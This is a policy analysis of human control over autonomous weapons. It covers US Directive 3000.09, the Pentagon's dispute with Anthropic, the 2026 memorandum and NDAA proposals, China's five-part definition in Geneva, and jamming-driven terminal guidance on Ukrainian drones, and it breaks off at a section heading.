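The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that the weapons would not start choosing new targets if they lost their radio link, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version omits this requirement. The omission matters less because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and need both reviews. But engineers no longer have this direct instruction, and the safeguard now depends on somebody classifying the weapon correctly.

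### Testing the phrase "specific target group"

A weapon classified as semi-autonomous is exempt from both reviews. The classification depends on what counts as a "specific target group", which is unclear in cases like the one Just Security described, where a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour across country, an illustrative figure, then after five minutes a tank could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of where the brigade saw it, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After twenty minutes it could be up to 10 kilometres away, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Whatever the speed, four times the delay produces sixteen times the area, and the larger area may contain other tanks, tractors and lorries.

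If a reconnaissance aircraft has tracked each tank since the first sighting and sends the tanks' positions to the swarm, the drones are still attacking the objects the operator selected, even though the tanks no longer drive in formation. That makes the weapon semi-autonomous on any sensible reading.

Without continuous tracking, the drones can only look for things that resemble the tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific target group, so a swarm that attacks every tank of that model within 314 square kilometres seems to be autonomous, even if most of the tanks it finds come from the original formation. Just Security more cautiously called the case uncertain and said the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It also warned that, if the swarm then broke the law of armed conflict, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target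 would be responsible.

The definition of semi-autonomous weapons also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the sensor will detect only the selected target. A supporter of the semi-autonomous label could argue that a swarm launched within a minute or two at a tank formation in open desert might qualify. The argument gets weaker with every minute of delay, and the directive sets no limit on the delay.

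The rule that a weapon must break off or consult its operator handles this case better than the definition does. If the commander meant to destroy that formation and the drones can no longer tell which tanks belonged to it, they should stop or ask the operator. The answer would be different if the commander meant to destroy any tank in the valley, but the programme would then have needed the senior reviews years earlier. The Pentagon classifies a weapon by how it is "intended to be used", long before it reaches combat. Commanders need approval to use it outside that classification, so much depends on whether a brigade under pressure recognises that it has started targeting any vehicle of a certain type instead of a particular formation.

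### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The directive governs what the Pentagon does with weapons. In early 2026, the debate shifted to whether a company that supplies AI may add its own limits.

In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law allows. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises how the strategy changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. The term had mostly referred to the Pentagon's own ethical principles, but it now means using models free of supplier rules that might limit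 lawful military applications.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not agree to those terms without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not oppose them in principle. The company objected that current models were not reliable enough, that this use would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians, and that the models could not match the judgment of trained troops. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability.

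Pentagon officials answered that the exception was unnecessary because they had no plans for weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected mainly to letting a company decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. Soldiers might depend on the software during an operation, and commanders and elected officials, not the supplier, are answerable for that operation. The official who spoke to NOTUS similarly placed responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

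The Pentagon has a good point about accountability. If every supplier had its own rules of engagement, commanders would struggle to plan, and voters have no say in a company's terms of use. But "any lawful use" gives less reassurance about autonomous weapons than it seems to, because American law does not prohibit them as a class. The main restraint is Directive 3000.09, which permits them with approval, and the administration ordered it rewritten four months later. A promise to stay within existing law and policy therefore left open the use that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

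The government also has a practical reason to listen to the supplier, because the people who know a model's weaknesses best work for the company that trained it. Government officials answer for the model's use, so if the government removes the supplier's limits, it needs another way to get that knowledge to commanders. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force, in a response to government auditors, complained that industry's proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

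The two sides did not settle. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence systems, and the company challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny.

### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The new version must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

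The memorandum also turned the government's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without government approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum names no company, but Horowitz said in remarks that puresource-news reprinted that the passages about companies clearly reflected the dispute with Anthropic.

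The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and requires that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so it is not simply an order to drop safeguards. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That standard suits a person on the loop, but it does not require anyone to approve an attack. For a munition that strikes once and destroys itself, corrective action after a mistake comes too late for whoever it hit. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

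The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the last public version. The work may have been finished without the public knowing. A law from December 2023 requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, but the notification need not be public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, due on 3 September. Until a text appears, nobody outside the government can say whether the two reviews, the exemptions or the human-judgment standard have survived.

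### What Congress proposed

Senators meanwhile tried to put some of the policy into law, where a defense secretary could not change it alone. They used the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. Field (2026) observed in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that Congress and the Pentagon had spent the past year in public disagreement.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's defense bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill on 16 June. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track people or groups in the United States whom the Constitution protects, or to plan attacks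 without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the provision on planning attacks could cover decision-support software, such as the AI targeting tools that American forces used against Iran. But the senators borrowed the directive's central phrase without explaining what human judgment would involve, so officials could satisfy it with either a careful study of each target or a quick look at a long list. The reporting duties might have more effect in practice, since lawmakers would at least learn when a weapon had attacked the wrong target.

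The nuclear provision is clearer. Guidance issued under President Biden had already barred removing a human from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control such decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. Nothing in the new memorandum suggests a plan to automate a launch, but the rescission shows how easily one president can withdraw another's guidance, which is a good argument for a statute.

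The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both versions, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. The bill was not yet law on that date.

The procurement and research headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for drone-centred reconnaissance units. None of them mentions human judgment or nuclear launch. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the Senate's limits, because the limits could be elsewhere in a very long bill. They are best treated as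 one committee's proposals. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include strong safeguards in the final act.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

While lawmakers argued over rules, the Pentagon kept trying to buy drones in large numbers. In August 2023, seven months after approving the revised directive, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. The department had fielded hundreds by the deadline. One of the programme's first purchases was the Switchblade 600, whose earlier versions needed an operator to choose the target. In programme descriptions like this, "autonomous" often covers any drone that can partly fly itself.

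In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services.

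The new command would also have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to combine buying with operations so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt equipment quickly. Hegseth presented this as the lesson of Ukraine, where he believes no single type of drone wins and adaptability matters most. Each military department will also create new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

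A memo of 30 November gave the planners until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to choose a commander for Trump to consider. The target date for the command to begin work is 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to Vincent, the memo noted that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The memo defined the mission as building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", and its mission statement did not mention who selects targets.

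The command therefore doesn't loosen human control by itself, since it could run an enormous fleet of drones with pilots choosing every target. But its method is hard to reconcile with the 2023 directive, which requires new senior reviews whenever a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. If engineers rewrite targeting software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, someone must decide each time whether the change is substantial. The services now submit weapons for review, and combatant commanders must keep to the approved uses. A command that both buys weapons and fights with them would have a strong interest in classifying every update as minor.

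The weapons now in use are less autonomous than the command's name implies. The Pentagon is reportedly developing weapons that could become fully autonomous, and Just Security cites Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed jet skis, as an example.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

Speaking at SpaceX in January, Hegseth called military AI a race in which moving too slowly would endanger the country more than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth complained that the department's committees took months or years, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The June memorandum adds that competitors are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that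 any policy may be out of date within six months and that the United States must consider what its adversaries will use in battle.

The most obvious need for speed, defending a ship from incoming missiles or drones, does not justify removing the senior reviews. The directive already exempts supervised weapons used for such defense, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in other urgent cases. The stronger argument for removing them is that slow approval of offensive weapons could leave American forces with software that no longer works against an enemy who changes tactics every month. It therefore matters how long the reviews take, which Hegseth's general complaint about committees does not show.

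There are also military reasons for caution. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops. American forces operate from other countries' territory, and a host government might close its bases or airspace after such an accident. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one by manipulating the software. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their soil, and set a deadline of 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS the following week, Hegseth's office had not replied. Gallego offers no evidence in the letter that an enemy has tried this, but his argument counters the claim that caution only helps adversaries.

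Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make killing easier, and therefore going to war easier. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the bill's AI provisions, objected on moral grounds: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

The former officials are harder to sort into two camps. Few people have done more to bring AI into the American military than Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme for analysing imagery and video. Yet in comments that puresource-news reprinted, Shanahan called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Horowitz was less worried about the rewriting of the directive, trusting the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because they have to fight with them. But Horowitz also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing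 into law that humans have the central role in decisions about force.

Horowitz's trust in military self-interest is reasonable for ordinary malfunctions, since no commander wants a drone that turns back towards its own side. It is less convincing for mistakes that harm foreign civilians, because a commander may never hear about those mistakes. The argument also depends on the testing offices having the staff and authority to find problems before a weapon is fielded.

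### Evidence on whether officials follow written safeguards

The Government Accountability Office published its audit on 14 October 2026, after two years of work. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: its five military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included tools for surveillance, tactical decisions and automatic target recognition. The department had 378 known AI uses in February 2026, and the auditors did not choose a representative sample, so the answers can't show how common a problem is.

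The audit examined the Responsible AI guidance, not compliance with Directive 3000.09. The guidance includes six general principles from a 2021 memo, among them oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the department had signalled that people should implement these principles, but without the force of a formal instruction.

| Survey question or record | Result |
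| --- | --- |
| Officials who had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said project requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI principles | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Components that had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or taken steps to | 9 of 10 |
| Authorised Responsible AI jobs filled, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |
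| Planned Responsible AI tasks still incomplete, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

Six officials identified risks, which is not necessarily a bad sign, because testing is meant to find them. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The four whose requirements did not match the principles are more worrying. Engineers build from the requirements, so a safeguard missing there is likely to cost more to add later.

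The staffing figures and the record of unfinished tasks come from the department's own officials and documents, not from the small survey. In 2023 the central AI office had permission to fill ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but its officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates this work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems in that period that working together would have helped with. Marine Corps staff reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much military targeting work takes place.

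These gaps also matter for the directive, although the auditors did not examine it. Before approving a weapon that uses AI, the senior reviewers must confirm that it is consistent with the Responsible AI implementation plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished. They must also confirm that a monitoring system is in place before fielding. A reviewer could refuse approval until what was missing was in place, but would have few specialists to consult.

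The auditors recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. A representative of the audit office told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October.

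## China: support for a narrow ban alongside rapid development

China has not published anything like the Pentagon's directive, with its named reviewers and list of exemptions. Outsiders know its policy mainly from what its diplomats have told other governments in Geneva. On 13 April 2018, at the end of a week of talks, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. France, Russia, Britain and the United States had rejected any new law at the same meeting, so China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, listed China, with an asterisk, among 26 countries calling for a ban. Chinese delegates told the campaign that China would ban the use of these weapons, but not their development or production (Wareham,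 2018, *Report on Activities*).

On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concluded from the two announcements that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

In 2016 China supported a binding protocol similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use and transfer of those weapons but not their development. This precedent fits autonomous weapons poorly. An army that has built them and trained with them could start using them on the first day of a war. Other countries could also hardly check whether China was complying, because a drone's autonomy depends on its software.

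China's written position in 2018 was more reserved than its announcement. A paper it had submitted a few days earlier did not call for a protocol. The paper cited general legal norms and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede the development of AI. It also described autonomous weapons very narrowly, by five characteristics that are still the core of China's position.

### The five characteristics

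China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) turned that description into a two-tier approach, a proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It calls the weapons to be prohibited "unacceptable" and gives them these characteristics:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon has a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
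3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once somebody has started the weapon, there is no way to stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** The weapon learns by interacting with its surroundings, and expands its functions and capabilities further than people expect.

China proposed a treaty ban on weapons that have all five characteristics. It also described the list as open to additions, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban further.

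"Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Each country would decide how to regulate them.

The Israeli Harpy is a good test of this definition because it is an autonomous weapon by almost any other standard and China bought some in the 1990s. The second system in the table is the type of uncrewed combat aircraft that China displayed at its September 2025 military parade. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes these aircraft as autonomous and designed to fly alongside piloted jets. Little is public about their software, so some entries are guesses.

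| Characteristic | Harpy | Uncrewed combat aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | Yes, it carries an explosive warhead | Yes, if armed |
| Autonomy | Yes, after launch | Doubtful, since it is meant to work with a pilot |
| Impossibility of termination | Probably, in the original version, which has no operator guiding it after launch | Doubtful, since a pilot or ground station could presumably call it off |
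| Indiscriminate killing | No, it homes in on radar signals | Nothing suggests it |
| Evolution | No, it looks for known types of signal | Nothing suggests it |
| Unacceptable? | No | No |

The ban would cover the Harpy only if it attacked without regard to its target and also changed its own behaviour in ways its makers did not expect. It's hard to imagine an army wanting such a weapon. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate attack, is enough to exclude almost every militarily useful weapon from the ban, and the law of armed conflict already forbids such attacks. The proposed treaty would therefore prohibit very little that China or anyone else could lawfully use now.

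The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own, much broader definition. Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary of military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That is close to what other governments mean by an autonomous weapon. But a weapon that works as the dictionary describes can distinguish enemy targets, so it does not kill indiscriminately and could never be "unacceptable" under China's definition in Geneva.

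The Harpy also exposes a gap between China's two categories. If nobody can suspend it after launch, it isn't "acceptable" either, and the 2022 paper has no rule for weapons that fit neither category. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reads China's position permissively: a weapon that lacks any one of the five characteristics may be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement, which in practice suits a human on the loop better than a human in the loop. The requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" is much stricter if read literally. It would rule out every autonomous munition without a radio link, and perhaps every drone whose link an enemy has jammed. China has not explained whether it would judge a drone by its design or by what its operator can do at that moment.

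Seven European countries, including France and Germany, also proposed a two-tier approach in 2022. They wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. This ban is also narrow, and it might well allow the Harpy, since a commander decides to launch it. But unlike China's ban, it does not also require a weapon to be indiscriminate and capable of evolving. The Europeans would also regulate the remaining weapons to ensure "appropriate human control", whereas China would let each country choose its own measures.

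China justified its narrow ban by arguing that autonomy in one part of an attack, such as reconnaissance, does not by itself cause indiscriminate harm, so general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and hinder peaceful uses of the same technology. It also asked the experts in Geneva to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons that target equipment from weapons that target people. These distinctions are sensible, and the ICRC relies on the second for one of its proposed bans. But China did not use them to decide what to prohibit, so the same five-part test would apply to an offensive weapon that targets people and a gun that defends a ship.

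### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernisation as a progression from mechanized forces to "informationized" ones, linked by sensors and networks, and then to "intelligentized" ones, which use AI in nearly everything from reconnaissance to command. The leadership officially endorsed this general idea in China's 2019 defence white paper, which placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". The white paper did not explain who would approve an attack in such a war, and the PLA has not released the text of the joint operations doctrine it began using on a trial basis in 2020.

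Foreign analysts fill this gap with articles from military journals and newspapers, which are much less authoritative. The writers are mostly officers and academics, who disagree with each other and sometimes want funding for a project. An article is evidence that an idea is respectable enough to print in China, but not that the PLA has adopted it.

Some of these writers expect machines to take over many decisions. Chen Hanghui, of a PLA command college, suggested in 2016 that combat might reach a "singularity", when human minds can no longer keep up and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* refers to more recent PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The article it summarises, from *The Diplomat*, interprets intelligentization as an effort to delegate battlefield decisions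 to AI and allow strikes with minimal human oversight. Some of the researchers may have this aim, but this is an interpretation of research, and no published Chinese order permits such strikes.

Other Chinese defence experts are more doubtful. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, and found in 2024 that experts saw serious technical obstacles, including poor data and systems that users could not trust. They worried that the weapons would not work, which is also a reason for commanders to keep control of them, but they were not asking for a ban.

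The PLA also has a political reason for caution. It is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its first duty is to keep the party in power. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Kania describes a command culture so centralized that the PLA hesitates to give its own officers much freedom, let alone machines. In such a system, an unpredictable machine is a political problem even if it never harms a civilian. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that its operators took offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Although a chatbot is very different from a weapon, the case shows that a system can work technically and still be politically unacceptable.

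For these reasons, Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. She also noted that the PLA seemed less troubled than others by moving the human from "in" the loop to "on" it, as long as it could be sure of controlling the weapon. An officer who supervises a hundred drones and can recall them is still part of the hierarchy, even without looking at each target.

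Distrust of officers can also be a reason to adopt AI. A leadership that doubts its commanders could cope with a fast, confusing war may prefer software that sends information directly to headquarters and recommends what to do. Such software would concentrate decisions at the top, where the party wants them. It would also make leaders more dependent on what it shows them and leave fewer people to notice its mistakes.

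### What China is buying, building and showing

The best evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In these notices, military buyers describe equipment or software they need and invite bids. Those in the study concern AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, reconnaissance and targeting. According to The Decoder, they include requests related to drone swarms, tools for making deepfakes, and autonomous decision-making systems. The PLA also favours prototypes and short deadlines, and is using large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

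A request for proposals shows only what the PLA wants to buy. The bidders may fail, or deliver a demonstrator that no combat unit ever receives, and the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices. Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence, because the buyer has chosen a supplier. A separate CSET report draws on 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. But even an award does not show that soldiers have the system or what their orders allow it to do. Probasco and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor such documents for early signs of deployment.

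At its September 2025 parade in Beijing, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, uncrewed ground vehicles, and underwater and aerial drones. The display shows that China has built at least the exteriors of these machines and wants people to see them. Observers cannot tell from a parade whether the machines select their own targets, or even whether their software is finished.

Manufacturers and universities disclose more, but they are also promoting their own work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms company, had unveiled a vehicle that uses the Chinese AI model DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their planning system, also based on DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. If the claim is true, a commander could not check even one per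 cent of them in time to be useful, and would have to trust the system to choose which ones to display. The planning tool is an AI decision-support system, so China's five characteristics don't apply to it.

This evidence suggests that China is working on drone swarms that could find targets and divide them among the drones, with one operator supervising many aircraft. It offers much weaker support for the conclusion that the PLA intends to let the swarms attack without approval. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no battlefield record for checking Chinese diplomats' assurances or manufacturers' advertising.

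### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

China's most specific promise about human control concerns nuclear weapons, where it had little to give up. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the American account, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Authority over China's nuclear weapons already rests with the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and automating the decision to use them would have meant giving up the power the leadership guards most closely.

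The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still use AI to interpret warnings of an attack, to judge whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear warhead, or to recommend a response. A president who had ten minutes to decide and launched because of a false alarm from software would still have complied with the statement. A navy could also comply while sending autonomous underwater drones to follow the other side's missile submarines, although this could make a frightened government more likely to fire first.

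The sentence does not cover conventional weapons, define human control, or provide a way to check compliance. Because it is a political statement and not a treaty, it does not legally bind either leader's successors. Other governments can still use it as a standard for judging any later move to automate launches. It also shows that Beijing and Washington could agree on a principle about AI while competing over nearly everything else.

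### China's position up to November 2026

Since 2024 China has explicitly said that it favours a binding treaty on autonomous weapons only "when conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute explains that this means after countries agree on definitions and scope. Chinese diplomats repeated the condition at the United Nations in October 2025, shortly before China abstained on a resolution urging progress towards such a treaty. Because the CCW works by consensus, China can keep supporting a treaty in principle while helping to delay it on the grounds that conditions are not yet ripe.

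In a working paper that November, China (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum and asked for substantive progress "as soon as possible", while insisting on a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. The paper did not mention a binding instrument. A white paper from China's State Council Information Office that same month, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), devoted a section to leading the governance of emerging fields. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) reads this white paper as a sign that Beijing wants to shape new security norms, including those on AI, and not just accept or resist rules that others write.

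Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, restated the position at the United Nations on 8 October 2026. Sun named four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes Sun as saying that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" and that no country should use AI to seek "absolute military superiority". Sun did not specify in the quoted remarks which weapons were "relevant". The principle of differentiated regulation fits the 2022 idea of different rules for different weapons.

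The Geneva conference in November left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This outcome suited China's stated position fairly well because it continued the talks without committing anyone to binding rules.

### Strategic ambiguity or concern about control

Kania called China's approach strategic ambiguity, meaning that China keeps its commitments vague to preserve its options. The terms of the ban China supports are consistent with this reading, since its definition exempts practically every weapon an army would want and the "use only" limit protects research. Supporting a ban also lets China put pressure on the United States, where public opinion can constrain the armed forces more than it can in China. Kania connected this with what the PLA calls legal warfare, the use of law to restrict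 an opponent and make its actions look illegitimate. China could gain these advantages without intending to sign a treaty.

China seems to want more than a propaganda advantage, which it could have gained by endorsing a sweeping ban that it expected Washington to block. Instead it has defended the same awkward list since 2018. Three of the five characteristics on the list describe a weapon that no human controls, that nobody can stop, and that develops in ways people did not expect. A party that insists on obedience from its army would fear such a weapon. The same fear appears in Kania's account of the PLA's command culture and may help to explain why Xi was willing to make the nuclear statement.

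Both readings can be right, because Chinese officials can sincerely want control but mean something different by it than the ICRC does. They want weapons that obey the chain of command and stop when told to. The ICRC also wants a person to judge whether each attack is lawful given the conditions where it happens. A party leader could be satisfied with a swarm that follows orders and stops when recalled, even if it was ordered to attack every truck in an area where civilians also drive. China's requirement that acceptable weapons comply with the law should exclude such a swarm, but China would judge its own compliance.

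As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review the legality of new weapons, but the Lieber Institute notes that it reveals very little about how it conducts these reviews. Other major powers are also secretive about their autonomous weapons, but the United States has at least published the questions its reviewers must answer. China would give better evidence of its concern about human control by publishing a similar document, or even a rule on what its drones must do when they lose contact with their operators, than by making further statements in Geneva.

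## Ukraine and Russia: autonomy to overcome jamming

Russia and Ukraine both attack with small drones that pilots fly by radio, and each side jams the other's signals, so drones routinely lose contact with their pilots. Engineers on both sides have responded with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. In most of the documented cases, a soldier still chooses the target and the software only steers the drone into it. A few reports describe drones that chose their own targets, but the evidence for these cases is much weaker.

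### How pilots lose their drones

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot flies it into the target while watching live video from the camera, so soldiers call it an FPV, or "first-person view", drone. Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the study and interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for it.

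A jammer drowns out the drone's radio link with powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, whom CSIS identifies as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even with a working link, the video may arrive two or three seconds late. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left.

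Many of these problems are worst in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is flying low and close to the jammer. Terminal guidance takes over for that stretch.

### From target lock to impact

CSIS describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, which manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot enters a code that unlocks the targeting function and flies the drone towards the target area by hand. The screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link is failing, the pilot can switch on a kind of cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side of the jammed zone.
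2. The pilot searches the video for a target, checks it in an enlarged picture and locks on to it.
3. The drone flies the final approach by itself. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on.
4. The software follows the target from one camera image to the next and adjusts the flight path. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.
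5. The drone hits the target or something close to it. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily the weak point.

A person makes the last decision when the drone locks onto its target in step 2, so the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop at the most important point. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack.

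The length of that gap depends on how far the drone is from the target when it locks on. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 11 seconds to cover 300 metres, 36 seconds for one kilometre and 72 seconds for two. A civilian car can pull up beside a parked target in 36 seconds. The gap is longer if the target is moving away. If a truck one kilometre ahead drives away at 60 kilometres an hour, the drone needs 90 seconds to reach it, and the truck covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. By then it may be in a village that the pilot never considered.

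### When the software looks for the target

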